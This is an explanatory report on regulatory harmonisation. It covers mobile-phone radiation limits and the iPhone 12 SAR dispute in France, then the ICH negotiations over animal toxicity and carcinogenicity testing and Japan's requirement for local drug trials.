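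Inertia explains the difference better. The FCC adopted the American standard of the day in 1996 and had still not formally reassessed it by 2012, when the GAO criticized the delay in *Exposure and Testing Requirements for Mobile Phones Should Be Reassessed*. The FCC opened an inquiry in 2013 but decided in 2019 to keep the limits. Loosening a radiation limit is probably also hard to defend in public, even if engineers support it.

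### The Soviet limits

The Soviet Union set far lower limits than either the United States or Europe. A table from the National Academies compares the American and Soviet limits at 0.3–3 MHz, a range that includes AM radio but not mobile phones. The American standard allowed an electric field of 632 volts per metre, and the Soviet standard allowed 15. Since absorbed power rises with the square of the field, the American standard allowed nearly 1,800 times as much absorbed power.

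Russian and Western committees did interpret the biology differently. Russia's Center for Electromagnetic Safety describes the national criterion as the absence of "even transient" disturbance to the body's balance, including any strain on its mechanisms for adapting. If someone sweats a little more to shed the extra heat, the Western approach treats this as normal temperature regulation, but the Russian criterion counts even this successful adaptation as a reason to lower the limit.

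There is also some evidence of national interest. The campaign site Space4Peace, in *Military dictates safety levels for Radiofrequncy Microwave Radiation*, quotes a Cold War report which warned that strict Western limits could have "unfavorable effects on industrial output and military function". The report also raised the suspicion that communist governments would claim to follow strict rules but exempt their own armed forces. The excerpt comes from an advocacy site and contains no request for a particular number, but it does show that someone had considered what the West could lose. Lin adds that military influence steered American research towards heating and fostered hostility to other findings. Military interests may therefore have helped to keep the Western criterion in place, but the difference in criteria would have produced a large gap even without them.

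### The iPhone 12 in France

On 12 September 2023 the French radio-frequency agency, ANFR, ordered Apple to withdraw the iPhone 12 from sale after testing 141 phones, according to ANFR's *Temporary withdrawal from the market of the iPhone 12* (2023). The laboratory first held each phone against the phantom to represent a phone in a hand or trouser pocket, where the limit for limbs is 4 W/kg. It also held each phone 5 mm away to represent one in a jacket or bag, where the limit is 2 W/kg. The iPhone 12 met the 2 W/kg limit at 5 mm, but the laboratory measured 5.74 W/kg at contact, above the 4 W/kg limit.

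Apple disputed how the laboratory had held the phone, but never the limit itself. The iPhone 12's Body Detect function allows more power when the phone lies still, as on a table, and less when its sensors register movement. The European Commission later set out the whole dispute in a decision that the Norwegian site Europalov reprints as *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsbeslutning (EU) 2025/1760* (2025). A first test in July 2022 gave 5.615 W/kg. Apple objected that the laboratory had clamped the phone so tightly that the sensors might not register movement, and proposed leaving a 1 mm gap and using a proprietary motor to shake the phone.

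ANFR refused because SAR was likely to be highest at contact and the motor might not reflect real use. In June 2023 Apple proposed a second protocol, in which the phone would touch the phantom and a technician would press the volume button every 20 seconds to trigger the sensors. ANFR accepted, and the test measured 5.74 W/kg, slightly higher than the first result. Apple then said that the phone's position had kept the technician from pressing the button, and that the laboratory had wrongly added 4G and 5G values that peaked in different places. The laboratory reported no trouble with the button and said that the phone exceeded the limit on 4G alone.

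Apple responded with a software update that stopped the phone from using the extra power. It arrived on 25 October 2023, and France lifted the ban on 15 December, according to ANFR's *IPhone 12 marketing can resume in France* (2023). The update took effect only on French networks, so a phone taken to Belgium could go back to its old settings.

Ireland's regulator relied on Apple's documents when it objected to the French measure, and did not test the phone. Apple has its European headquarters in Ireland, so it is easy to suspect a national interest. But the regulator also made a sensible request, regardless of its motive, that the Commission examine the testing and give all member states a common position.

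The Commission sided with France in August 2025. It held that where a standard allows any distance from 0 to 5 mm, the laboratory should use the distance that gives the highest SAR. It also rejected proprietary test tools, especially where the maker does not disclose the algorithm. Apple still disagrees but has extended the update to the whole EU, according to its *Understanding iPhone 12 and SAR testing*.

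### One procedure, two limits

For years, the IEEE and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) also had separate written procedures for measuring SAR. In 2020 a joint working group replaced both with one document, IEC/IEEE (2020) 62209-1528. A laboratory can now scan a phone once and calculate the 1-gram and 10-gram averages from the same readings. Manufacturers avoid much duplicate work, and no government has to change its limit. There is a separate dispute over which laboratories may run the test, notably Chinese ones.

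It was easier to agree on the procedure than on the limit, but the procedure can matter as much. Tested at a distance of 5 mm, the iPhone 12 would have stayed on sale. The European phone standard in force at the time referred to a 2010 measurement method, which had no instructions for phones with power controls like the iPhone 12's, so ANFR and Apple had to negotiate their own method. The joint standard of 2020 already covered proximity sensors and time-averaged SAR. A draft amendment, IEC/IEEE (2025), covers time averaging and the phone's position again, and the version IEEE lists for 2026 adds sections on SAR in the hand.

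### Does either limit track a harm?

Both limits are based on heating, which does occur at high enough levels. According to Lin's summary of the current guidelines, 20 W/kg over 10 grams for six minutes would warm tissue in the head by about 2 °C, and the public limit is a tenth of that level, or 2 W/kg. The corresponding level for limbs is 40 W/kg, so the iPhone 12 exceeded the legal limit at about a seventh of the exposure that the guidelines treat as harmful. With so large a margin, many phones that fail the test will not heat anyone dangerously, and the choice between 1.6 and 2 W/kg only changes the size of that margin.

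Critics worry most about cancer, but there is no agreed cancer effect against which to validate either test. In 2011 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified this radiation as "possibly carcinogenic". The agency's advisers have twice asked for a new evaluation, but *U.S. policy on wireless technologies and public health protection*, a critical paper from December 2025, reports that the agency had not set a date. The main evidence since 2011 comes from rats. In 2018, reviewers of a large study by the US National Toxicology Program found "clear" evidence of a rare heart tumour in exposed males, and an Italian institute reported the same tumour at much lower exposures.

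Japanese and Korean researchers then set out to check the American result. The Japanese half, reported in *The International Collaborative Animal Study of mobile phone radiofrequency radiation carcinogenicity* (Imaida, Kawabe and colleagues, 2026), exposed male rats to 4 W/kg over the whole body, 50 times the public limit, for more than 18 hours a day for two years. One rat developed the heart tumour in the exposed group and one in each of the two control groups, and the researchers found no DNA damage. This weakens the best evidence for a cancer risk, although with about 70 rats in each group the study could have missed a small increase in such a rare tumour, and the American study had gone up to 6 W/kg.

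The human evidence supports the same conclusion. A review of 63 papers for the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain tumours. Lin objects that the review contains little new data and that some of its authors had reached the same conclusion before. These objections justify further study, but they do not establish harm. Nothing in this evidence shows that a phone just over either limit is more harmful than one just under it, so neither test has been shown to be a valid predictor of illness from ordinary phone use.

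American regulators are nevertheless examining phone radiation again. In *Environmental Health Trust v. Federal Communications Commission* (2021), a federal appeals court held that the FCC had not properly explained, when it closed its inquiry in 2019, why its 1996 limits were still adequate. The court did not rule on whether phones are dangerous. Fox News reported that early in 2026 the FDA removed web pages with what a government spokesperson called "old conclusions" about phone radiation. On 17 September the FCC asked for comments on the points the court had sent back, and the US health department opened a broader inquiry into health effects (HHS, 2026). Comments closed in late October. According to ARRL's *FCC and HHS Initiate New Proceedings on RF Exposure* (2026), neither proceeding changes the current limits, but either could lead to a change later.

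## How did the ICH regions settle which animal tests a new drug must pass?

Governments agreed on how to measure a phone's radiation but kept their own limits. In the 1990s, drug regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States tried to go further by agreeing on the studies a company must complete before it can sell a new medicine. They disagreed about how long to give a drug to dogs, and settled halfway between their existing rules. They also disagreed about whether to look for cancer in mice as well as rats, and settled on a quicker mouse test that nobody had yet shown to work.

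### Six founders and five steps

The ICH grew out of trade talks. *Global Approach in Safety Testing* (van der Laan and DeGeorge, 2013), a book by participants in the later negotiations, reports that a European Commission delegation visited Japan with European drug companies in 1988 and identified differing technical requirements as an obstacle to cooperation. The companies argued that reducing these differences would make new drugs cheaper to develop. Fernand Sauer, who ran the Commission's pharmaceutical team, writes in its preface that ordinary trade missions had produced few tangible results, so he started taking scientists along. He chaired the first ICH steering committee in Brussels in April 1990.

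Each region sent its regulator and the trade association of its research-based drug companies:

| Region | Regulator | Industry association |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | European Commission | European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries Associations |
| Japan | Ministry of Health and Welfare | Japanese Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association |
| United States | FDA | Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA) |

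The industry's international federation ran the secretariat. The World Health Organization, Canada and the European Free Trade Association sent observers, but patients and consumers had no representatives of their own.

A guideline goes through five steps. Experts from the parties draft a text (Step 1), and the steering committee releases it for consultation (Step 2). Each regulator then collects comments in its own region, and the experts revise the draft (Step 3). The regulators endorse the final version (Step 4) and put it into effect under their own laws (Step 5).

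The ICH cannot impose a guideline on anyone, and Sauer notes that each regulator can block the process at any stage. A regulator content with its existing rule therefore has a strong bargaining position, because it keeps that rule if the talks fail. Sauer also says that the companies had only a consultative role, though critics doubt this was true in practice.

### How long to dose a dog

To find out whether a drug slowly damages the body, a company gives it to rodents, usually rats, and a second species, usually dogs, for months and then examines their organs. At the first ICH conference, in 1991, the three regions agreed to cut the rodent study from 12 months to six. Europe and Japan were ready to do the same for dogs. The FDA did not agree because its files showed changes in dogs between six and 12 months, according to Pink Sheet's *Dose Selection for Carcinogenicity Studies*, a 1993 trade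 report. A company that wanted to sell in all three regions therefore often ran both a six-month and a 12-month study.

The original plan was a new study to compare the two durations directly, but the parties could not agree to run it. They had to rely on existing results, which researchers had already interpreted in opposite ways. *A Comparison of the Results of Studies on Pesticides* (Baetcke, Phang and Dellarco, 2005) summarizes the dispute. In 1992 Lumley and colleagues reported that all significant effects in dogs had appeared within six months for 55 of 56 drugs, and recommended six-month studies. A year later Contrera and colleagues at the FDA compared 27 pairs of dog results, saw new findings after six months in five of them, and recommended keeping the 12-month study. Late findings were about ten times as common in the FDA's sample (19 per cent) as in Lumley's (2 per cent). Both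 samples were small, and researchers have to judge which late findings count as significant.

The three regulators then searched their own files and jointly re-examined 16 cases. The result was ICH's *Duration of Chronic Toxicity Testing in Animals* (1998), known as S4. In some cases the regulators found nothing new at 12 months. In others they could not agree whether the six-month and 12-month studies were similar enough to compare. But in "a number of cases" animals showed harm by 12 months that nobody had seen at six. The regulators never agreed on how worrying these findings were or what they meant for patients, but they agreed that a nine-month study "would, or could" have detected them, and chose nine months.

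### Was nine months a finding?

The evidence ruled out some study lengths. Six months is too short for some drugs if late findings matter at all, and the regulators concluded that 12 months was usually unnecessary. But nine months is exactly halfway between the two, so the regulators may have split the difference.

The review gave much less support for choosing nine months in particular. Suppose a laboratory finds healthy livers in dogs after six months and damaged livers after 12. The damage appeared at some unknown point in between. If every point is equally likely, a nine-month study would catch half of such cases and a ten-month study two thirds, so the phrase "could have been detected" fits either study. The review also couldn't show how often the extra months matter because, according to Baetcke and colleagues, the regulators had looked only at drugs with significant new findings after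 six months.

Nine months was therefore a midpoint that the evidence allowed, but the regulators could have defended eight or ten months with the same data. It was still an acceptable choice, because any single number would have let a company replace two dog studies with one.

Public consultation did not test the number. The ICH released the draft in July 1997, and the FDA published it for comment that November. The agency received no comments, and the text did not change, according to the FDA's *International Conference on Harmonisation; Guidance on the Duration of Chronic Toxicity Testing* (1999).

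Both sides also kept part of their old rules. European law still accepted six months, as S4 notes. In a note attached to the guideline, the FDA said it would accept six months for drugs that people take intermittently, such as migraine treatments, but might prefer 12 for the first drug to act on a new biological target. So the developer of a new kind of drug could still face a 12-month study in the United States and a six-month study in Europe. The ICH's 2009 guideline on the timing of safety studies also included the European exception, as EUPATI's *Non clinical requirements before first in human studies* shows.

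All of these comparisons are between shorter and longer animal studies, so they can show what a shorter study misses in dogs but not how well dogs predict harm in patients. Later evidence has the same limit. *Role of chronic toxicology studies in revealing new toxicities*, a review of Merck's own compounds, found that 24 of 32 long non-rodent studies revealed no damaged organ that studies of about three months had missed. But late findings in rodents or non-rodents helped to end the development of three drugs. Baetcke and colleagues concluded that for 74 of 77 pesticides, a 13-week dog study would have served as well as a study of a year or more. Long studies seem to rarely add important findings, but those findings can affect whether a product is developed further. Neither review shows whether they appear by month six, nine or 12.

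### The fight over the mouse

Cancer tests posed a different problem, because the regions already agreed on the main requirement. All three expected companies to give a drug to both rats and mice for most of the animals' lives, typically 18 to 24 months. *Science, politics, and health in the brave new world* (Abraham and Ballinger, 2012) traces this common standard to the late 1970s and argues that the ICH set out to reduce it even though it was already harmonized.

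The regions differed over details such as the top dose. The FDA had traditionally insisted on the highest dose the animals could tolerate, while Europe and Japan also accepted a dose more than 100 times the human one. The ICH's 1993 draft listed five acceptable ways to choose the top dose, Pink Sheet reported. As a result, no region had to declare its old method wrong.

The regions found it harder to agree on which species to test. Industry and European regulators proposed dropping the long mouse study, saying that mouse tumours had no bearing on human risk or on decisions about new drugs. The FDA refused, arguing that the drugs most dangerous to people are those that cause cancer in more than one species, and that a test in rats alone cannot identify them.

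Both sides could draw on six surveys of existing drug data, which EMA's *ICH guideline S1B(R1) on testing for carcinogenicity of pharmaceuticals* (2022) summarizes in its original 1997 text. Regulators had very rarely acted on a drug because of mouse tumours alone. Among drugs that caused tumours in only one of the two species, about twice as many did so in rats as in mice. Mice were also prone to liver tumours that may be irrelevant to people. But mouse results may have contributed to decisions based on several kinds of evidence, and they had helped identify drugs that caused tumours in both species.

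In 1993 Daniel Casciano, an FDA scientist, described another way to halve the work and use far fewer animals, which was to test only one sex in each of two species. The parties chose a different compromise in guideline S1B, which the ICH adopted in July 1997. A company would run one long study, normally in rats, and either a long study in a second species or a shorter test, such as one in genetically engineered mice.

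Engineered mice are born with a genetic change that makes them prone to cancer. Some carry an added cancer gene (the Tg.AC and rasH2 strains), while others lack a working copy of p53, a gene that suppresses tumours. In theory, a drug that promotes cancer should cause tumours sooner in these mice than in ordinary ones, so a six-month test should be enough. The test mattered most for drugs that cause cancer without damaging DNA, because cheap laboratory tests on cells can detect DNA damage but miss these drugs.

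In 1997 that was still a hypothesis. The guideline describes the new methods as "under investigation" and says it is critical to evaluate any new method before using it on drugs. Some of the ICH's own experts acknowledged that nobody had validated the engineered mice for cancer screening.

### Validation after adoption

The validation took place mainly in the early 2000s. Abraham and Ballinger, who interviewed 53 regulators, company scientists and other experts, describe a $35 million programme involving 55 laboratories. About 30 companies, mainly drug makers, provided most of its core funding. All nine members of its steering committee came from industry, although some subcommittees included outside advisers. The programme did not consult IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer agency. One of the programme's leading industry supporters justified this by calling the agency "political".

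The programme tested 21 compounds. Six cause cancer in people and 15 do not. Because some compounds went through several strains of mouse, the six carcinogens account for 32 tests:

| Result for the six human carcinogens | Tests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly identified | 17 | 53% |
| False negative | 9 | 28% |
| Equivocal | 6 | 19% |

The mouse tests were much more accurate for compounds that do not cause cancer in people. They gave correct negative results for all the compounds that do not cause cancer in rodents either, and for 82 per cent of those that cause cancer only in rodents.

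The mix of compounds can make a poor screening test look good. The next table shows how many of 21 compounds each of two hypothetical tests classifies correctly.

| Invented test | 6 carcinogens, 15 harmless | 14 carcinogens, 7 harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Clears every compound | 15 correct (71%) | 7 correct (33%) |
| Catches half the carcinogens and clears everything else | 18 correct (86%) | 14 correct (67%) |

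Reporting carcinogens separately solves that problem, but six are too few to measure how often a test misses one. A test that misses one carcinogen in four would still have an 18 per cent chance of catching all six. With 15 carcinogens, the chance of catching them all would fall to about 1 per cent.

Including many harmless compounds made scientific sense because the main complaint about ordinary mice was that they gave false alarms, and these compounds could show whether engineered mice gave fewer. But the companies also had a commercial reason to care more about false alarms, which can stop a profitable drug, than about missed carcinogens. A former senior FDA scientist told Abraham and Ballinger that regulators would have picked different compounds. A shortage of carcinogens probably doesn't fully explain the choice either, since a later industry analysis drew on 76 compounds that IARC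 classed as known or probable causes of human cancer.

The 53 per cent figure is also limited evidence against the guideline, because it combines results from different strains and S1B never proposed using engineered mice alone. The US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences found that the mice alone missed significantly more human carcinogens than the old pair of long studies. They did better alongside a long rat study, which is how companies would use them. The British government's expert committee on carcinogenicity nonetheless concluded that none of the engineered strains was suitable to replace the long mouse study. The FDA and its European counterpart, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), accepted the programme's more favourable interpretation of the results.

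### What happened in use

Companies could choose which engineered mouse to use, so they could pick the one less likely to produce a positive result. Tests in the Tg.AC mouse were positive for 60 per cent of the drugs that companies had tested in it and submitted to the FDA. Few companies chose it, though one reason may be that regulators considered it suitable only for drugs applied to the skin. Most chose the p53 mouse. By the mid-2000s, tests in that mouse had been negative in all five applications to the EMA that included them and in 16 of 17 to the FDA.

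Most of the 16 drugs had caused tumours in rats and tested positive for DNA damage, so regulators began to suspect that the p53 mouse was missing carcinogens. From the mid-2000s, the FDA and the EMA recommended 25 animals of each sex in every dose group instead of 15.

Suppose a drug causes tumours in one mouse in ten. A group of 15 mice has a 21 per cent chance of containing none with a tumour, a group of 25 has a 7 per cent chance, and a group of 50, the size used in the long studies, has a 0.5 per cent chance. Larger groups do not help if a drug causes cancer by a route that the engineered gene does not affect. One FDA regulator pointed out that few chemicals cause cancer in only one way, and that nobody would test a drug in 20 different strains.

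### Was it industry capture?

Regulatory capture means that an agency comes to favor the interests of the companies it regulates over those of the public it should protect. *Reshaping the carcinogenic risk assessment of medicines* (Abraham and Reed, 2003) concludes that the ICH was speeding up drug development at the expense of safety standards. *Progress, innovation and regulatory science in drug development*, also by Abraham and Reed, extends this criticism to toxicology in general and argues that talk of innovation legitimized lower standards.

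Abraham and Ballinger add a financial motive. Their interviewees estimated that a six-month mouse test saved about $750,000 per drug. An extra year of sales under patent could be worth a billion dollars for a best-selling drug. Abraham and Ballinger think the FDA was less captured by industry than the European regulators were, because it resisted dropping the second species. They see the larger test groups as both agencies' attempt to recover their reputations.

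Regulators and toxicologists reply that the long mouse study was not worth defending. Van der Laan, Andersson and colleagues (2023), in *EMA commentary on the ICH guideline for testing for carcinogenicity of pharmaceuticals*, point out that mice develop many tumours without any drug and that strains differ genetically. They also question the FDA's argument about two species, because some antipsychotic drugs cause tumours in both rats and mice by acting on the same biological target, so the second species adds little independent evidence. Several of these writers are European regulators, and van der Laan has worked on ICH cancer guidelines for years, so they are partly defending their own position.

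Both sides can be right, because the long mouse study may have been a poor test and the regulators may still have replaced it with one they had no good reason to trust. The evidence that industry controlled the validation is strong, but the evidence that patients suffered is much weaker. Abraham and Ballinger say only that the ICH's pledge not to compromise safety "may not have been upheld".

Staff also moved between regulators and companies, which is harder to interpret. Joseph DeGeorge was the FDA's contact for the dog guideline in 1999. By 2013 he was at Merck and had co-written the industry analysis that prompted the next revision of the cancer guideline. One would expect moves like this if industry had captured the regulators, but also if few people in the world understood these studies.

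### Evidence before adoption

Before making that revision, S1B(R1), the regulators collected evidence. The industry analysis had suggested that results from earlier studies could often predict the outcome of the two-year rat study, making it unnecessary in those cases. In 2013 the ICH proposed to test this claim on drugs whose rat studies were planned or still running. Health Canada's *Proposed Change to Rodent Carcinogenicity Testing of Pharmaceuticals* (2013) made clear that no company could skip a study in the meantime.

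*ICH S1 prospective evaluation study* (Bourcier, McGovern and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Companies wrote down their predictions before they knew the outcome. Reviewers at up to five regulators then judged each prediction without knowing the company or the drug's identity. The companies thought the rat study would add nothing for 31 of the 45 drugs with complete results. At least one regulator agreed on 24 of these, but all the regulators agreed on only 12. Those 12 drugs out of 45 are the basis for the estimate that companies could avoid about 27 per cent of rat studies.

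The regulators' caution seems to have been justified. They unanimously rejected the company's argument in seven cases, and in three of those the rat study later showed tumours or a doubtful sign of them. They also made at least one serious error, when they agreed with the company that a heart drug was very unlikely to cause cancer in rats or people. The rats developed cancer of the uterus at about twice the exposure expected in patients. An earlier six-month study had shown enlarged uteruses, and the revised guideline treats changes in the weight of reproductive organs as a possible warning.

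This process was better than the one in the 1990s and is evidence against complete capture, but it still had weaknesses. The companies chose which drugs to submit, so the 27 per cent figure may not apply to drugs in general. The study also measured success against the rat study, which is an imperfect guide to cancer in people.

It also leaves the old argument about mice largely unsettled, because it tested whether regulators could do without the rat study. The 2022 text still recommends a mouse study even when a company can skip the rat study, preferably one in genetically engineered mice rather than the two-year version. Van der Laan and colleagues record that the EU delegation objected, on the grounds that the rat was the more relevant animal, so a drug that did not need a rat study could hardly need a mouse study. Regulators outside Europe evidently still saw some value in the mouse, more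 than 20 years after the FDA had refused to give it up.

### The Japanese mouse

Companies that test drugs in an engineered mouse today mostly use rasH2, which came from Japan's Central Institute for Experimental Animals. Companies in Europe and the United States seldom used it in the early 2000s, but according to EMA no other strain has become as widely used. The 2022 revision lets companies set the top dose at 50 times human exposure for rasH2, but not for the other strains.

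The evidence for rasH2 is better than it was for p53. A survey of 53 drugs found rasH2 about as sensitive as the two-year studies to carcinogens that damage DNA, according to *Comprehensive genotoxicity and carcinogenicity assessment of molnupiravir*. But regulators wanted animal studies mainly to detect carcinogens that do not damage DNA, and the few rasH2 results they saw during the prospective study did not consistently match the results in rats.

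Recent work has not closed the gap. *A novel carcinogenic mouse model*, published in November 2025, presents a rival strain that also carries a human cancer gene. The new mice were susceptible to MNU, a chemical often used to check such strains. But MNU is a strong carcinogen, which makes it an easy test, and the 1997 compromise showed the risk of relying on a new mouse before trying harder tests.

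Researchers are also looking for ways to use fewer animals. *Reducing animal use in carcinogenicity testing* (Manuppello, Van Der Laan and Madia, 2025) includes a case study of pregabalin, a drug for epilepsy and nerve pain that causes tumours in mice without damaging DNA. Doctors still prescribe it, which fits the claim that mouse tumours alone seldom keep a drug off the market.

### National interest or shared industry interest?

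Drug companies in all three ICH regions wanted much the same thing, fewer and shorter studies that every regulator would accept. In the GSM trials, by contrast, French, German and Nordic companies wanted different designs to win. A six-month mouse test saved an American company as much as it saved a Japanese one, so the main conflict was between companies and the more cautious regulators, and only secondarily between regions. A country can favour its own firms much more directly by demanding drug trials in its own population than through rules on animal tests.

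Differences in law and in attitudes to risk explain the regional split over the dog study better than protectionism does. European law already accepted a six-month study, and by 2022 it also required researchers to avoid using animals wherever another method would do. A protectionist explanation is possible, since an American company needed 12 months of data to sell at home, while a European company needed them only to enter the American market. But there is no record of the FDA or an American company arguing for 12 months on those grounds, and the FDA had its own data to support its position.

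Japan's interest in the rasH2 mouse is more plausible. A Japanese institute developed the mouse, and the Japanese industry association supplied the evidence for the dose rule that now applies only to this strain. But nobody has produced a record of Japan asking for a rule to promote its own strain, and companies would have looked for an alternative anyway because p53 had performed poorly.

The companies' shared interest was visible again after the FDA proposed guidance in June 2026 to reduce animal testing for cancer drugs. PhRMA supported the aim but said success would depend partly on flexibility with related ICH guidelines, according to Regulatory Focus' *Stakeholders call for flexibility in guidance aimed at reducing animal testing*. A company saves little by skipping a study for the FDA if it still must run it for Europe or Japan.

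## Were local drug trials in Japan a safety measure or a trade barrier?

After animal studies, a company tests a new drug in people, usually in three phases. In phase I, it gives the drug to a few dozen people, mostly healthy volunteers, to check its safety and measure how much reaches the blood. In phase II, it looks for the right dose. In phase III, it compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. Until the mid-1980s, a company that had done all this abroad had to repeat almost all of it in Japanese subjects before it could sell the drug in Japan.

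American companies considered Japan's requirement for local drug trials a trade barrier. Japan's health ministry said the trials protected Japanese patients, whose bodies and medical care differed from those of Americans. In 1998 the ICH adopted a guideline, E5, that both sides could accept because it did not settle their main disagreement.

### The three repeats

The United States raised Japan's requirement for local drug trials in 1985, in talks about opening Japanese markets. *Japan and Taiwan in the Wake of Bio-Globalization* (Kuo, 2005), a thesis based partly on interviews with negotiators, reports that Japan's health ministry agreed to accept foreign clinical data except where it saw "immunological and ethnic differences". Companies still had to repeat in Japan their studies of how the body absorbs and clears a drug, their dose-finding studies and their comparative trials. These "three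 repeats" are the core of phases I, II and III, so the concession was small.

Kuo argues that protectionism does not explain Japan's position. The health ministry, which handled the talks on medicines, had little responsibility for promoting industry. Its officials seem to have sincerely believed that the Japanese were a distinct population. This evidence about motives is useful, but much of it comes from the officials themselves, and a sincere belief can still protect domestic interests.

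Japan itself brought the dispute to the ICH. The other delegations rejected the topic in March 1992, but Osamu Doi, who led the Japanese delegation, insisted on putting it back on the agenda. Doi wanted scientists to settle the dispute, and the ministry also preferred a forum where the United States could not so easily threaten trade sanctions.

### Who had to prove what

Kuo's *Bring the State Back in the Global/Genomic World* explains that Europe and Japan started from opposite presumptions. Europe assumed that individuals differ more than populations do, and wanted extra trials only where someone had shown a real difference between populations. Japan wanted every trial repeated unless someone had shown that Japanese and foreign patients were similar.

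The two rules lead to different decisions only when evidence is scarce, as it usually is for a new drug's effects in other populations. The decision then depends on which side has the burden of proof. If no Japanese person has ever taken the drug, it can go on sale under the European rule but needs more trials first under the Japanese one.

The negotiators did look for evidence. Uchida (2009), a member of the working group, reports in *History of the Discussion on Ethnic Difference at ICH* that the group surveyed individual blood-level data for about 80 drugs. Kuo describes a Japanese analysis of eight new drugs. For most of them, blood levels in Japanese and other subjects were within a factor of two of each other, and levels varied more within each group than between the groups.

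The most cited example was UL-01, a drug of the same type as the epilepsy medicine mephenytoin. Researchers gave it to six Japanese and twelve Swedes. Two of the Japanese and one of the Swedes had extremely high levels of the drug in their blood. Their levels differed from their own group's average by more than the two groups' averages differed from each other. European experts concluded that race hardly mattered. Tohru Uwoi, who represented Japanese industry, objected that the study was too small to show that.

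Uwoi had a point. According to figures Kuo cites, about 20 per cent of Japanese people and 5 per cent of white people break down mephenytoin slowly. High levels in two of six Japanese subjects and one of twelve white subjects would fit those rates. If slow metabolism caused the high levels, they depended on individual genes, though those genes are more common in Japan. With only six Japanese subjects, there was also a 26 per cent chance of including no slow metabolizer.

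The ministry nevertheless gave way on blood-level studies, where its own researchers had found little difference, and defended the later phases.

### Twenty drafts

The working group first met in September 1992 and needed more than five years. Uchida gives the sequence of drafts:

| Drafts | Main proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | Accept foreign phase I studies only | American and European industry objected |
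| 4–5 | "Triage" of drugs, and several algorithms | No consensus, because it was impractical |
| 7–8 | A bridging study in place of repeated phase II and III trials | No consensus |
| 9–12 | A "complete clinical data package" | The group went back to the bridging study |
| 13–19 | The bridging study again | Led to the agreed text |
| 20 | Final draft | Confirmed |

Kuo places triage and the bridging study in somewhat earlier drafts, but in the same order.

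The group had compiled about 40 possible ethnic factors, from liver enzymes to religious beliefs and the relationship between doctor and patient. According to Kuo, one proposal was to arrange such factors in a decision tree that would show which of a drug's trials needed repeating. The tree's questions included whether populations break the drug down differently and how wide its range of effective doses was, but the tree grew too large to use. A separate proposal, triage, would have sorted whole drugs by characteristics such as how long patients would take them, so that some could skip further local trials. It failed because drugs differ too much for a guideline to list every case.

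Roger Williams of the FDA then suggested the bridging study. ICH's *Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data* (1998), the final text of E5, defines this as a study in the new region that allows regulators to apply foreign results to the local population. It may be a short study of the drug's effect on a measure such as blood pressure, or a full controlled trial. One successful study should usually be enough.

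Western companies took this to mean that most drugs would need no more trials, and that a suspicious drug would need one small trial. The Japanese ministry took it to mean that every drug needed a local study, though a smaller one than before, unless the company could prove similarity. Chikayuki Naito, the Japanese expert who reported for the working group, told Kuo that the idea was "just what we pursued".

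The text of E5 supports both interpretations. Under E5, regulators should request only the data they need to judge whether foreign results apply. But it also allows a regulator with little experience of foreign data to ask for a bridging study "even for compounds insensitive to ethnic factors", which greatly weakened the surrounding criteria. The European Medicines Agency's *Questions and Answers Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data* (2006) confirmed in its fourth answer that the need for a bridging study is "always a matter of judgment".

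Some of this vagueness had a good reason. According to MRCT Center's *Combined Slides from Beijing Workshop* (2015), the drafters avoided being too prescriptive because the information a regulator needs depends on the drug, the patients and the experience so far. That explains why E5 has no single checklist, but not why a regulator may ask for a study of a drug that meets all the criteria for skipping one. Kuo's explanation, that delegations reached a political compromise because they could not agree on the burden of proof, fits that clause better.

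Even the word "race" was open to interpretation. *Understanding Race at the Frontier of Pharmaceutical Regulation*, a 2008 article on the same negotiations, reports that the official who prepared the Japanese version first translated "race" as *jinshu*, a biological term. A supervisor changed it to *minzoku*, which refers to a people or nation.

### One text, two practices

Taiwan was not a member of the ICH, but it adopted E5 and interpreted it much as the Western companies did. Its regulator asked for a bridging study only when it considered a drug ethnically sensitive, and it welcomed data from other Asian countries. Kuo reports that up to 2003 the regulator requested bridging studies in 15 of 62 applications (24 per cent). Being accommodating served Taiwan's own national interest, because it wanted recognition from international bodies that mostly excluded it.

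Japan was stricter. The ministry said in answers published alongside E5 that it would often need a comparative study in Japan "for the time being", and that it could not give concrete standards for when two populations' results were "similar". By October 2003 it had based 30 of about 230 new approvals (13 per cent) on bridging. This is not comparable with Taiwan's 24 per cent, because Taiwan's figure is for requests for extra studies, while Japan's is for drugs approved with the help of foreign data.

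A bridging study could also be nearly as large as the trial it replaced. The Japanese company Eisai had tested donepezil, its Alzheimer's drug, in an American trial in which 316 patients took either a placebo or the 5 mg dose. For Japan, it ran the same comparison in 228 patients. The main saving was not having to test the 10 mg dose again.

In a survey that Kuo cites, 34 of 59 companies rated the ministry's handling of foreign data as poor or very poor. One company representative told Kuo that the bridging study was just a new way of keeping some trials in Japanese university hospitals, under the supervision of senior physicians. At a 2003 meeting, Elaine Esber, who had represented the FDA when the ICH began and now worked for industry, passed on a list of complaints, including that governments were using E5 "as a trade barrier" and that it had led to requests for more studies instead of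 fewer.

Donepezil is some evidence against the view that Japan required local trials to protect its own companies. The rule shielded Eisai, the Japanese company that developed the drug, from foreign competitors, but it also made Eisai pay for a second trial. Donepezil became available in the United States in late 1996 and in Japan only in 1999. The rule was not the only cause of this delay, because Eisai had chosen to develop the drug for the American market first.

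### When a population needs a different dose

Eltrombopag raises the number of platelets, the blood cells that help stop bleeding. *Surveys/Research Exploring Japanese Phase I Studies in Global Drug Development* (Hirano, Yamada and colleagues, 2021) reports that in phase I the same dose produced 1.9 times as much exposure to the drug in Japanese subjects as in others, and raised their platelet counts more. Differences in body weight explained only part of this. For patients with the bleeding disorder ITP, the approved starting dose is 12.5 mg a day in Japan and 50 mg elsewhere.

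If exposure rises in proportion to the dose, a Japanese patient taking the foreign starting dose of 50 mg would get about as much exposure as a non-Japanese patient taking 95 mg. The higher exposure matters because too many platelets can cause blood clots. The FDA had no Japanese industry to protect, yet the American label also recommends a lower starting dose for patients of East Asian ancestry.

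Eltrombopag also shows the weakness of the early evidence in the E5 talks. Its 1.9-fold difference is "within a factor of two", the range that the researchers had treated as insignificant.

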